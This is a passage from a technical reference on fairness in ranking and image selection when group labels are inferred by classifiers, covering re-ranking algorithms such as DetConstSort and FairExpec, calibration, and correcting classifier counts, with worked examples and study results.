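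The attention ratio is the average attention per person in the worst-placed group divided by the average in the best-placed group, so 1 is ideal. It assumes that attention falls by a constant proportion from each place in the list to the next.

The table shows these measures for four images, two of women and two of men, with a target of one half for each gender. The first image is assumed to receive half the attention, the second a quarter, and so on.

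| Order | Skew for women in the first two places | NDKL | Attention ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Man, man, woman, woman | 0 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Man, woman, man, woman | 1 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Man, woman, woman, man | 1 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Woman, woman, man, man | 2 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

All four lists are half women. The first and last have the same NDKL and attention ratio because neither measure depends on which group is ahead. NDKL also can't reach zero here, because the first position can hold an image from only one group.

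Ghosh and colleagues assigned 1.5% of the attention to the first place. At that rate, the first 46 places receive about half. This may suit a recruiter who reads far down a list, but clicks in web search are much more concentrated in the top places.

### The re-ranking algorithm

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes DetConstSort, a ranking algorithm from LinkedIn. If a group's target share is p, the first k places must contain at least pk of its members, rounded down, for every k. A group with a target of 25% needs one member in the first four places and two in the first eight.

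DetConstSort builds the list in three repeated steps:

1. Move down the positions until the minimum for at least one group rises.
2. Put that group's highest-scoring remaining member in the next free place.
3. Move this person up past anyone with a lower relevance score, unless the swap would push someone below the last place that still meets their own group's minimum.

Geyik and colleagues proved that this algorithm always meets the minimums for any number of groups, provided that each group has enough members. LinkedIn's live system used a simpler algorithm, DetGreedy, which has the same guarantee only for up to three groups. In a three-week test in 2018, DetGreedy raised the share of recruiter searches that met the gender minimums at every position from 33% to 95%. The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted didn't change significantly.

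The LinkedIn system counted inferred genders. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) reports that the system inferred them from first names. The 95% figure therefore appears to describe the inferred labels, and the true gender mix could have been different.

### Simulations with six population mixes

Ghosh and colleagues first tested DetConstSort on simulated people. They set six target mixes of three or four racial groups, generated 1,000 people per group with random relevance scores, and re-ranked them into lists of 300. They varied label accuracy from 10% to 100% and averaged 100 runs at each level.

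Both NDKL and the attention ratio got worse as the labels became less accurate. The results also depended on the mix of groups. When the target shares were fairly even, NDKL stayed low at every accuracy, but attention was uneven when the labels were inaccurate. Ghosh and colleagues call mix E the worst case and describe it as one large group and three much smaller ones. Their table lists mix E as four equal groups, so they seem to mean mix F, which has shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%.

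In some simulations, the list without re-ranking was fairer than the re-ranked one. Very inaccurate labels may explain part of this result. Random guessing among three groups is right a third of the time, so labels that are only 10% accurate are worse than guessing.

One target mix in the simulations was 70% Asian, 20% Black and 10% White. The pool held equal numbers from each group, so about a third of an unadjusted list would be Asian. If errors are split evenly between the two wrong groups, re-ranking with 10% accurate labels would lower that share to about 20%, while 80% accurate labels would raise it to about 59%. In this set-up, any labels more accurate than random guessing move the average shares towards the target. The simulations are therefore weaker evidence against good classifiers than the finding about unadjusted lists might suggest.

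### Chess players, founders and riders

The second test used real rankings downloaded in January 2021: 3,251 chess players ordered by rating, 3,308 US start-up founders ordered by early-stage funding raised, and 1,115 equestrian riders ordered by rating. All three sources gave self-identified gender, though only as male or female. For race, three crowd workers labelled each photograph, and the majority label became the person's perceived race.

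Ghosh and colleagues compared the original order with re-rankings based on inferred labels. They also ran DetConstSort with the self-identified genders and perceived races, which gave the best result the algorithm could be expected to achieve. They used the same reference labels to calculate the fairness of every list.

Three pipelines inferred race from names, using EthCNN, Ethnicolr or NamePrism, and gender from first names, using Genderize. A fourth used DeepFace to infer both race and gender from the photographs.

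On the chess list, all four pipelines gave much less fair results than the reference labels did. EthCNN with Genderize made the list less fair than it was in its original order. White and Asian men had dominated the top of that order, and correcting it required moving White women far up the list.

A few errors among highly ranked players had large effects. EthCNN labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic men, and three Hispanic men as White men. DetConstSort then gave places meant for Hispanic men to others, and Hispanic men ended up with a smaller share than in the original order. The name-based pipelines also labelled some high-scoring men as women. These men already ranked near the top, so they met the minimums for women. The algorithm therefore moved few real women up, and women received less attention than before the re-ranking.

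The founders' list was the fairest to begin with, but the inferred labels created new problems. NamePrism labelled three high-scoring Black men as White or Asian, so DetConstSort moved two low-scoring Black men to very high positions to fill the places for Black men. Black men, a small group, became over-represented. Hispanic men remained under-represented because all five people whom the tools labelled as Hispanic men were White or Asian.

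On the riders' list, inferred labels worked much better overall. The original order was far from proportional, and re-ranking brought NDKL and the attention ratio closer to their values with the reference labels. But most pipelines left Asian men with too few places and too little attention. The exception was NamePrism, which labelled six of seven Asian men correctly. Some White women mislabelled as Asian men moved up sharply, and White women became over-represented in some lists. Hispanic men weren't disadvantaged in the original order but were after re-ranking.

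NDKL can look good in such a case because small groups contribute little to it. If a group with a 1% share disappears entirely and the others keep their proportions, the divergence at that position is about 0.015, roughly half the 0.029 produced by a 60–40 split between two groups that should be equal. Checking skew separately for each group would reveal the exclusion.

### Why relevance measures miss these failures

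The usual quality measure for a ranking is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). It adds up the relevance scores, weighting higher places more, and compares the total with that of the best possible order. On the chess list, none of the re-rankings noticeably changed NDCG, whether or not they made the list fairer. In the simulations, NDCG fell only slightly, mostly for mixes with one dominant group.

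NDCG doesn't use group labels, so replacing a woman with a man who has the same relevance score doesn't change it. Large pools also contain many people with high scores. In the simulated pool with a 70% Asian target, perfect labels would double the share of Asian people selected, while the average score of the 300 people selected would fall only from 0.95 to about 0.92. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) makes the same point about software that ranks job applicants, which can have a high overall NDCG while systematically demoting one group.

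Recall was also uninformative in the earlier tests of Post-hoc Bias Mitigation, where it fell by about the same amount with perceived and inferred gender labels.

How far people move in the ranking isn't a reliable warning either. Inaccurate labels led to larger moves in the simulations but smaller ones on the chess list, because the algorithm failed to move up the women who needed it.

### Labels from names and photographs

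DeepFace is the most relevant of these tools for image collections, which often lack names. All the race tools tended to label people from minorities as White, but DeepFace, unlike the name-based tools, also tended to label women as men. It made the same error on the generated faces in the study by Doh and colleagues.

DeepFace followed the general pattern. Its labels produced a chess list much less fair than the one from the reference labels, and a riders' list closer to the reference result. The worst failure that Ghosh and colleagues trace to a specific tool came from EthCNN, which infers labels from names and made the chess list less fair than no intervention did. Their discussion doesn't link the losses of Hispanic riders to any one tool. The study therefore shows that photo-based labels can fall well short of the best result, but its clearest examples of harm don't show how often a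 face classifier would cause similar harm.

The small size of some groups adds further uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues removed any combination of race and gender that made up less than 1% of a list, but a group of 12 riders could remain. Its proportional share would be about three of the 300 places, so one person more or less would change its skew by about a third. A single list can show that a group lost places, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen with other riders or another classifier.

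### Weighing the advice against inferred labels

Ghosh and colleagues advise developers not to use inferred labels for fair ranking unless they are "extremely accurate". They don't give a threshold, and no single accuracy figure could serve as one, because the effect of errors also depends on the pool and the relevance scores.

The riders' list is the strongest evidence against a complete ban on inferred labels, because they corrected much of a large imbalance that would otherwise have remained. The founders' list was already nearly as fair as the algorithm could make it, so there was little to gain and errors could easily do harm. But a large initial imbalance doesn't guarantee success, as the chess list shows.

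The advice against using inferred labels is most convincing for hiring and other decisions where a lower rank can deprive someone of an opportunity, especially when there are many small groups. A better average does little for Hispanic men who drop in the ranking because of how someone else was labeled. The case for a ban is weaker for a page of images balanced only by gender. Such a page has two large groups, the best face classifiers make few errors on clear portraits, and the earlier image experiments show that inferred labels can remove most of an imbalance.

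*Are Fair Learning To Rank Models Really Fair?* instead examines inferred gender in models trained to produce fair rankings. The rankings were fairer when the inferred labels were more accurate. The paper makes a milder recommendation, which is to evaluate the inference tool carefully before using it.

### Newer research on measuring ranked lists

Research from 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on measuring fairness with inferred groups. Jaenich and colleagues start from a standard correction for classifier errors. If a classifier labels 23% of a list "woman", recognises 95% of women and wrongly labels 5% of men, the corrected share of women is

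$$\frac{0.23-0.05}{0.95-0.05}=0.20.$$

Error rates measured on a general test may not hold for the top results of a query. Jaenich and colleagues therefore run the same query on a separate labelled collection and learn the correction from the top results there.

They tested this on Wikipedia, using 97 queries and a labelled collection of 10,000 articles. Their best method, which uses the classifier's full range of scores, reduced the average error in a measure similar to NDKL from 0.068 to 0.037 for gender and from 0.212 to 0.132 for geographic location. With each attribute reduced to two groups, the method was only slightly better than counting labels, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The method estimates a list's true composition but can't identify which labels are wrong, so it wouldn't repair a bad re-ranking by itself.

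Imana and colleagues found that uncorrected labelling errors can hide bias in the delivery of online adverts. Mislabelling makes the two groups look more alike than they are, so an audit can miss a real difference, particularly if the difference or the sample is small. If an auditor relies on inferred labels, the same problem could make a re-ranked list appear fairer than it is.

LinkedIn now measures racial fairness by estimating the probability of each race from a member's surname and location, without assigning anyone to a single group. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. In a test of one ranking system, they found no sign that members of historically marginalised groups were ranked too low or too high in the top six places. The test needs many pairs of people in adjacent ranks, so they merged Black, Hispanic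 and Native American members into one group. The test could therefore have missed a disadvantage for only one of the three.

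## Using probabilities in place of hard labels

Most classifiers produce a score and then convert it to a single category, called a hard label. An image with a 55% chance of showing a woman and an image with a 99% chance both become "woman", and a quota counts each as one woman. A balance constraint can instead use the probabilities directly, so that the less certain image counts as 0.55 of a woman and 0.45 of a man.

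Mehrotra and Celis built a selection method, FairExpec, on this idea. It keeps the selection formula from the beginning of this reference, but applies each group's lower and upper bounds to the expected number of images in that group instead of the number given its label.

### How FairExpec works

Let $q_{ig}$ be the probability that image i belongs to group g. For each image, the probabilities for all groups add up to 1. As before, $x_i$ marks whether image i is selected. The expected number of images from group g is the sum of the probabilities of the selected images, and the constraint becomes

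$$L_g - \delta n \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} q_{ig}\,x_i \;\le\; U_g + \delta n .$$

The tolerance δ loosens the bounds slightly, because the true number of images from a group will differ from the expected number by chance.

Finding the best set of whole images under this constraint is NP-hard. The problem is easy with hard labels because each image adds exactly 1 to one group's count, so choosing the top-ranked images from each group gives the best set. When images instead add fractions such as 0.37 and 0.82, even deciding whether any set satisfies the bounds can be very slow.

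FairExpec avoids the difficulty by first letting each $x_i$ take any value from 0 to 1, so that a fraction of an image can be selected. This turns the task into a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with many thousands of variables. The method then rounds every fractional value up to 1.

Rounding changes little because few values are fractional. A linear program has a best solution at a corner of the region its constraints define. At a corner, nearly every image has a value of 0 or 1, and only the group bounds and the set size can force a value in between. With p groups, at most p images have fractional values, so the finished set exceeds its target size by at most p images.

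### An example with six images

Suppose a page has room for four images and should show two women and two men. The table gives each image's relevance and the probability that it shows a woman. To keep the example simple, the tolerance is zero.

| Image | Relevance | Probability of a woman | Hard-label quota | Linear program | After rounding up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.95 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
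| B | 0.93 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.88 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.85 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| F | 0.84 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Images selected** | | | **4** | **4** | **5** |
| **Expected women** | | | **1.5** | **2.0** | **2.4** |

The hard-label quota treats C, E and F as women and takes the two most relevant, C and E. Their labels are also the two least certain, so the set contains only 1.5 women on average. The linear program takes all of F, which is almost as relevant as E and much more likely to show a woman. It then adds half of B and half of E to bring the expected number of women to exactly two.

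Rounding up adds both B and E, which gives five images. If the page has room for only four, the program can choose between B and E at random. The set then has either 1.7 or 2.3 expected women, and the average is still 2. Mehrotra and Celis used random rounding in their simulations and got similar results when they rounded up.

FairExpec can also show that a target is impossible to meet. If no image has more than a 40% chance of showing a woman, no selection can have an expected share of 50% women, so the linear program has no solution when the tolerance is small.

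### Why the probability must depend on relevance

A simpler version of the method gives the same probability to every image with the same label. If 83% of the images labelled "woman" show women, each image with that label adds 0.83 to the count of women. With two labels, this is equivalent to the adjusted quota from the composition formula.

The simpler version fails when relevance differs between groups, as in the earlier example where the mislabelled men ranked at the top. FairExpec therefore defines $q_{ig}$ as the probability that an image belongs to the group, given its relevance score as well as its label and any other information. A highly relevant image labelled "woman" might then have a 0.5 probability of showing a woman, and a less relevant one 0.95.

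Mehrotra and Celis tested the difference on simulated job applicants, 37% of whom were Black. The simulation gave Black applicants unfairly low relevance scores, and each run chose 100 of 2,000 applicants, aiming for proportional representation. The researchers replaced a growing share of the race labels with wrong ones. To estimate the probabilities, they divided a separate sample of 2,000 applicants with known race into 20 bands of relevance and measured the share of Black applicants in each band.

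Each selected set received a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect balance. With correct labels, all the methods that used race scored between 0.94 and 0.98. When half the labels were wrong, which made them pure noise, the version with one probability per label fell to about 0.74, the same as selecting by relevance alone. FairExpec stayed above 0.94 throughout because relevance still carried information about race.

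This result depends on the separate sample having correct race labels and coming from the same distribution as the applicants. A search engine would need a comparable set of human-labelled images, ideally for the same kind of query.

### What the guarantee promises

Mehrotra and Celis proved a guarantee for FairExpec with p groups and a set of size n. With probability at least

$$1 - 4p\exp\left(-\frac{\delta^2 n}{3}\right),$$

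the selected set has three properties. Its total relevance is at least that of the best set that meets the bounds with the true labels. It contains at most p images too many. And it exceeds the bounds for any group by at most p + 2δn images.

This guarantee is more useful for large sets, such as training data, than for a page of image search results. For two groups and 95% confidence, setting 8 exp(−δ²n/3) to 0.05 gives δ = √(15.2/n). With 100 images, δ is about 0.39 and the permitted error is 2 + 78 = 80 images. If the target is 50 women, a set with no women would satisfy the guarantee. With 10,000 images, δ is about 0.039 and the permitted error is about 780 images, or 8% of the set.

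The typical error is much smaller than the guaranteed limit. If the probabilities are right and the images are independent, the standard deviation of the number of women in a set of 100 is at most 5. A set expected to contain 50 women would then have between 40 and 60 at least about 95% of the time. The guarantee is loose because its proof uses a general inequality that holds for any combination of probabilities.

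Some error is unavoidable. Mehrotra and Vishnoi, who extended the approach to ranked lists, give the example of a pool in which every image has a 50% chance of showing a woman. However an algorithm ranks this pool, the first two images will show the same gender half of the time. Mehrotra and Vishnoi proved that the unavoidable error in the first k places, relative to a group's limit, shrinks only about as fast as 1/√k.

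Both guarantees assume that the probabilities are accurate and that, given the probabilities, whether one image shows a woman is independent of whether another does. Real image collections can violate both assumptions.

### Simulations in which the assumptions hold

When the goal is equal representation of two groups, the fairness score is 1 minus the difference between the groups' shares of the set. A set of 60 men and 40 women scores 0.80.

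The clearest case for using probabilities comes from a simulation with unequal error rates. Each of its 500 trials selected 100 people from a pool of 500, 40% of whom belonged to a minority. Relevance was random and unrelated to group. Hard labels were wrong for about 40% of the people labelled as the minority and 10% of those labelled as the majority.

Without a constraint, the average score was about 0.81, which reflects the 40–60 split in the pool. Equal quotas on hard labels lowered it to below 0.7, which agrees with the composition formula's prediction that only about a third of the selected people would belong to the minority. FairExpec raised the score to above 0.92.

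The improvement comes from selecting more people labelled as the minority. Each of them has only about a 60% chance of belonging to it, so FairExpec has to fill roughly four fifths of the set with them to reach an expected 50 minority members. With these probabilities, random variation alone would limit the average score to about 0.93, so FairExpec did almost as well as any method could. It reduced relevance more than the hard-label quotas did.

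In another simulation, Mehrotra and Celis inferred race from surnames, using US census records. They selected 100 people from 1,000 and aimed for equal numbers of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic people. They used income as the measure of relevance and drew it from real income distributions for each race.

| Method | Fairness score |
|---|---:|
| Relevance alone | 0.28 |
| Penalty for imbalance among hard labels | 0.70 |
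| Quotas on hard labels | 0.79 |
| One probability for each label | 0.84 |
| FairExpec | 0.89 |

Hard labels did much better here than in the previous simulation because the initial imbalance was far larger. Even so, the gap between the largest and smallest groups was about 21 people with hard-label quotas and 11 with FairExpec. Equal representation reduced total relevance, by up to a third for some methods.

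Both simulations favour FairExpec by design, because each person's true group was drawn from the same probabilities that the algorithm received. The probabilities were therefore exactly right. The simulations show how much better than hard labels probabilities can do when they are accurate, but a real classifier's probabilities may be less accurate.

### The test on the Occupations images

Mehrotra and Celis also ran FairExpec on the Occupations dataset. A face detector found a face in 4,494 of the 5,825 images with a perceived gender label, and an existing classifier scored each face for gender. The test used the 41 jobs in which at least 80% of the images showed one gender, 12 of them mostly female and 29 mostly male.

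Each of 200 trials drew 500 images from these jobs and selected 100, with relevance based on Google's original ranking. The target was an equal number of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical images. FairExpec raised the score from 0.48 to 0.86, so the gap between the two counts fell from 52 images to 14 out of the 100 selected. The version with one probability per label reached 0.79.

Hard labels also improved on the unconstrained set in this test, though probabilities corrected more of the imbalance. Both methods that used hard labels scored above 0.48 but below 0.79. The real images therefore don't repeat the simulated result in which a hard-label quota made the set less balanced.

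Each set in the test mixed pictures from all 41 jobs, so a surplus of men among the plumbers could offset a shortage of men among the welders. Unlike the test, an image search for "plumber" has to produce a balanced page from pictures of plumbers alone. The score of 0.86 does not measure the balance within each job.

Mehrotra and Vishnoi used the same 41 jobs to test ranked lists of 25 images. Their algorithm applies the constraint on expected numbers to the first k places for every k, with more slack when k is smaller. On a similar score that gives extra weight to the top places, it reached 0.81, while three algorithms that used hard labels reached at most 0.77.

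Selecting a set with FairExpec and then ordering it by relevance scored at most 0.70, worse than the hard-label algorithms, because a constraint on the whole set allows the majority to fill the top places.

### What makes a probability calibrated

FairExpec needs calibrated probabilities. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) defines calibration as a match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the items that a model gives a 70% chance of being positive should be positive. A classifier's raw scores are often not calibrated, even when its labels are accurate.

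Mehrotra and Celis calibrated their classifier with a simple method called binning:

1. Divide the raw scores from 0 to 1 into 20 equal ranges.
2. Sort human-labelled images into these ranges by their raw scores.
3. In each range, find the share of images that show women.
4. Give every new image the share found for its range.

If the classifier gives an image a raw score of 0.83 for "woman" and 62% of the labelled images that scored between 0.80 and 0.85 show women, the image receives a probability of 0.62.

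Calibration is different from accuracy. A classifier that gives every image in a pool with 20% women a probability of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell any two images apart. The opposite can also happen. Suppose a classifier scores every woman 0.9 for "woman" and every man 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.5, its hard labels are all correct, and equal quotas produce an even set. FairExpec, taking the scores at face value, looks for a set with an average score of 0.5. If s is the true share of women, then

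$$0.9s + 0.3(1-s) = 0.5,$$

which gives s = 1/3. The probabilities produce a set with twice as many men as women, although the classifier never makes a mistake. Hard labels depend only on which side of the cut-off a score falls, so they are immune to this kind of error.

### How calibration breaks when the images change

Probabilities that are right for one pool of images can be wrong for another. A blurred face might have a 50% chance of showing a man if it comes from a collection with equal numbers of women and men, but the same face almost certainly shows a man if it comes from the search results for "plumber".

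If the classifier treats women and men the same way in both pools, and only the gender mix changes, Bayes' rule gives the correction. Let π be the share of men in the pool used for calibration and π′ their share in the new pool. A probability q of showing a man becomes q′, where

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

An image with a 0.4 probability of showing a man in an evenly split pool has a probability of about 0.86 in a pool that is 90% men. Without the correction, FairExpec would count the image as 0.6 of a woman instead of about 0.14.

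In the Occupations tests, both experiments calibrated the scores on images from all 96 jobs but used them only for the 41 most lopsided ones. Mehrotra and Vishnoi checked the images with a calibrated probability of 25% to 50% of showing a man, and more than 75% of them had the perceived label "man". The probabilities therefore overestimated the number of anti-stereotypical images, which may be one reason FairExpec reached only 0.86.

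The calibration was still better than it would be for a new search, because it used human labels for the same images that the algorithms later selected from. In practice, a search engine would calibrate on one collection and select from another, and the two could differ in cameras, poses and clothing as well as in the mix of groups. Bayes' rule corrects only for the difference in the mix of groups.

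Multicalibration is a stricter standard. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) describes it as requiring predictions to be right on average within each of a chosen family of subsets, with weaker guarantees for rare subsets. For image search, each job could be one subset, so a label given a probability of 0.4 would be correct about 40% of the time among plumbers and also among nurses.

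Meeting this standard takes many more labels. The Occupations test had 4,494 images, or about 225 for each of the 20 ranges. Dividing them among 96 jobs would leave two or three images per range for each job. It's more practical to estimate only the share of women in each job from a small labelled sample, then apply Bayes' rule. Adding attributes makes the task harder because, as *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* points out, the number of subgroups to check grows exponentially with the number of protected attributes.

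Inferred probabilities can improve balance even when they are imperfectly calibrated. Mehrotra and Vishnoi also ranked chess players, using names to infer gender and whether a player was White. Of the players with more than a 75% inferred chance of being non-White men, only 31% belonged to that group. Their algorithm still scored 0.67 for balance, compared with about 0.61 for the hard-label methods, and all the methods improved on the ranking by relevance.

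### A test in which hard labels did better

*Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval* provides the strongest evidence against FairExpec. It compared FairExpec with the paper's own method, Post-hoc Bias Mitigation (PBM), which applies a quota to hard labels. Both methods used CLIP's relevance scores and the same small gender classifier. FairExpec received the classifier's probabilities and had to make the expected numbers of women and men almost exactly equal. The table gives AbsBias@100, the measure used earlier for PBM, where 0 is best.

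| Images and attribute | CLIP alone | FairExpec | PBM with a trained classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2013 images, gender | 0.623 | 0.250 | 0.140 |
| 2019 images, gender | 0.357 | 0.262 | 0.117 |
| 2019 images, skin tone | 0.500 | 0.279 | 0.096 |

FairExpec reduced the bias in every case but always left more of it than the hard-label quota did. For gender on the 2019 images, it removed only about a quarter of the imbalance. It found slightly more of the relevant images in that test (44.2% recall against 42.1%) but fewer in the skin-tone test (34.7% against 37.9%).

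The paper offers two explanations. One is that the images aren't independent, because they all come from Google's biased search results. The other is that the classifier's probabilities were unreliable on these images, because it was trained on the everyday scenes in MS-COCO.

Every 2013 image has a perceived gender, and the expected numbers of women and men in each set were almost equal. If the probabilities were accurate and the images independent, chance would produce an average bias of at most about 0.08, even if every image had a 50% chance of showing a woman. The measured bias was three times as large, so either the probabilities must have been badly wrong, or the images must have been far from independent, or both.

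Dependence between errors alone would make the number of women vary more from one search to the next, without changing the average. Wrong probabilities can shift that number in the same direction in every search for a job. The two problems can occur together. If a classifier mistakes most female firefighters for men, its errors are related to one another and its probabilities for that job are wrong.

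Unreliable probabilities are the more likely main cause because the adaptation used the classifier's scores without recalibrating them, whereas Mehrotra and Celis had calibrated theirs on the Occupations images. The adaptation also selected images separately for each job, and a single set of probabilities is least likely to be accurate across jobs because the mix of genders changes most between them. The same classifier's hard labels were accurate enough to work well, as in the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.3.

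The comparison is therefore a fair test of using raw classifier scores as probabilities, and it shows that hard labels can be the safer choice. It does not test how FairExpec would perform if someone first calibrated the scores on a few hundred labelled search results. PBM also treats unclear images differently, which may have helped it on the 2019 images but not on the 2013 ones.

### Lessons from labels based on names

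*Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) reports a much larger test of hard labels against probabilities, based on names. The researchers inferred the race of 19,998 voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records self-reported race, and used the inferred labels to estimate how much more often Black voters register as Democrats than White voters do. The true rates were 73.3% for Black voters and 20.4% for White voters, a gap of about 53 percentage points.

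Hard labels from every tool understated this gap by 36% to 65% of its size. Weighting each voter by the probability of belonging to each group understated it even more, by 58% to 81%.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose half of the voters have names that give a 70% chance of being Black, the other half have names that give a 30% chance, and everyone else is White. If 73% of Black voters and 20% of White voters are registered Democrats, then about 57% of the first group and 36% of the second are Democrats. With hard labels, everyone in the first group is counted as Black and everyone in the second as White, so the estimated gap is 21 points. Weighting by the probabilities mixes the two groups a second time and shrinks the gap to 8 points.

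An estimator called BIRDiE came within 0.03 of the true gap of 0.529. It also starts from probabilities based on surnames and, in two versions, on where people live. But it estimates race and party together, so a voter's party registration helps to estimate the voter's race. BIRDiE assumes that party preference doesn't depend on surname among people of the same race in the same area. Versions that modelled each county separately missed the gap by up to 0.12.

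Selecting images is easier in one respect, because a balance constraint needs only the number of people in each group, and calibrated probabilities add up to the right number on average. In a sample of voters that was 25% Black, the probabilities from pyethnicity, a name classifier trained on voter files, added up to 24.7%, while its hard labels gave 22.2%. But probabilities based only on surnames added up to about 15%, so probabilities can also be badly wrong.

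Those surname probabilities have the same weakness as the image probabilities. When the most likely race had a probability between 40% and 60%, it was correct only 36% of the time. The probabilities were based on the make-up of the US population, whereas the sample deliberately included equal numbers of White, Black and Hispanic voters.

Labels can become more accurate without the probabilities improving. Pipal and colleagues combined the surname and address probabilities with answers from language models, which raised accuracy from 74.1% to between 77.9% and 79.4%. The combined probabilities were overconfident because the language models had used the same surnames, so the calculation counted that evidence twice. A system that combines a face classifier with CLIP could also be overconfident if both rely on hairstyle.

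Missing labels caused a separate problem. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, labelled only half of the voters, though 89.3% of those labels were correct. It left 75% of Black voters unlabelled, compared with 18% of Hispanic voters. The Black voters for whom it answered "Unknown" were also older than average (55 versus 50). Its labels overstated the true 4.3-year age gap between White and Black voters by 6 years. Leaving voters unlabelled caused 4.4 of those 6 years, and wrong labels caused the rest.

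Pipal and colleagues filled in the missing labels with pyethnicity's, which almost eliminated the error in the age gap. But the wrong labels remained, and the combined labels understated the gap in party registration by more than Haiku's labels alone did.

Image classifiers can leave people out in a similar way. In the Occupations test, the face detector found no face in 23% of the images with a perceived gender, and Mehrotra and Celis dropped those images before calibrating. The people in them can't be selected, even if the probabilities for the remaining images are perfectly calibrated.

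## Checking who is really in the selected set

If a classifier helps choose a set that is half "women", the same classifier will label half of that set "women", whoever the pictures show. With the 70% accurate classifier in the earlier example, equal quotas gave a set with about 23% women, but a recount with that classifier would still give 50%. The recount can only confirm that the program applied the quota correctly. This circular check is also the most likely explanation for the perfect balance that Celis and Keswani reported on CelebA.

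A real check needs information from outside the labels used for selection, such as the classifier's error rates, a different classifier or human annotators.

### How far a classifier's count can be off

Researchers who study image generators often use a classifier to count the women and men in a generator's images. Teo and colleagues tested how accurate these counts are. They used two generative adversarial networks, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, which learn to make images by competing with a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. Four crowd workers labelled each of about 9,000 images per generator, and the majority label became the reference. Workers could choose "unidentifiable", and the researchers discarded the 3% of images with that label.

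Women made up 64.2% of the StyleGAN2 images. The table shows the share of women that five classifiers counted, averaged over 30 batches of 400 images, and the share after correcting for their error rates.

| Classifier | Women labelled correctly | Men labelled correctly | Women counted | Women after correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 98.3% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.8% | 97.5% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
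| ResNet-34 | 93.2% | 97.6% | 59.6% | 63.4% |
| VGG-16 | 80.1% | 91.9% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| CLIP | 99.8% | 97.5% | 65.3% | 64.5% |

Teo and colleagues report relative error, which is the difference between the counted and true shares divided by the true share. Across both generators and two attributes, gender and black hair, the first four classifiers had average accuracies of 84% to 97% and relative errors of 4.98% to 17.13%. VGG-16 had the largest error in the table, with a difference of 11 percentage points between the counted and true shares.

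CLIP had an average accuracy of 98.7%. Its errors were below 2% on images from the two networks but ranged from 1.49% to 9.14% on images from Stable Diffusion. The 9.14% is a relative error. For the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", 18.6% of the images showed women and CLIP labeled 20.3% as women, a difference of only 1.7 percentage points.

Inaccurate classifiers tend to make a skewed collection look more even than it is. Teo and Cheung (2021), in *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, call this the "pinching effect". If π is the true share of women, c is the counted share and the classifier has the same accuracy a for both genders, then

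$$c - 0.5 = (2a-1)(\pi-0.5).$$

When a gender classifier is 95% accurate, its count shows 90% of the true distance from an even split. At 70% accuracy it shows only 40%, so a collection with 20% women appears to have 38%. This happens even if the classifier wasn't used to choose the images.

A classifier that is more accurate for one group than the other can also make an evenly split collection look skewed. In one test on real photographs, a classifier that judged whether people looked young was right for 74.9% of one group and 85.2% of the other. It put only 45% of the images in the first group when the collection was evenly split.

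### Correcting the count

The correction reverses the earlier equation for the labelled share, $c = \pi a_w + (1-\pi)(1-a_m)$, where $a_w$ and $a_m$ are the classifier's accuracies for women and men. Solving for the true share gives

$$\pi = \frac{c-(1-a_m)}{a_w+a_m-1}.$$

For ResNet-18 on the StyleGAN2 images, this is

$$\frac{0.610-0.017}{0.947+0.983-1} = 0.638.$$

The true share was 0.642, so the correction reduced the relative error from 4.98% to 0.62%. It worked almost as well for VGG-16, whose error fell from 17.13% to 0.93%. With more than two groups, the method uses one equation for each label and takes the error rates from the full confusion matrix.

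Calibrating the classifier's scores is not a substitute for the correction. In another test, the average error was 12.4% without calibration, between 10.1% and 14.5% after three standard calibration methods, and 2.0% with the correction. One of those methods, temperature scaling, makes the scores more realistic but never changes which label an image gets, so the count stays the same.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by $a_w+a_m-1$ also magnifies chance variation in the count. If both accuracies are 70%, a margin of error of 5 points becomes 12.5 points, and any uncertainty in the accuracies would widen it further.

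The accuracies must also hold for the images being counted. They did in this study, partly because the classifiers and the generators were trained on the same collection of celebrity portraits. ResNet-18 recognised 94.7% of the women in its validation portraits and 94.0% of those in the StyleGAN2 images. Teo and colleagues warn that the correction can perform poorly if the validation images differ much from those being counted. Search results for firefighters would be a much harder case than generated portraits.

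Classifier errors matter less when comparing two collections, because they largely cancel if the classifier's accuracies are the same for both. Teo and colleagues point out that the lowest error they measured with one type of classifier was larger than the improvements of 0.32% to 2.35% that some methods for balancing image generators had reported using the same type. But when they re-examined one of these methods, correcting for classifier errors barely changed the improvement. The majority gender fell from 72.7% to 68.0% of the images in the uncorrected counts, and from 73.8% to 69.0% in the corrected ones.

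### Why the correction fails after selection

The correction can't rescue the circular check. Equal quotas always make the counted share 0.5, and if the accuracies are both 70%, the formula gives

$$\frac{0.5-0.3}{0.7+0.7-1}=0.5.$$

Any other equal accuracy above 50% gives the same answer. The result is wrong because selecting images by their labels changes the error rates within the set. This table shows a set of 100 images from the example with 23% women. The counts are rounded to whole images, but the percentages are calculated from the unrounded numbers.

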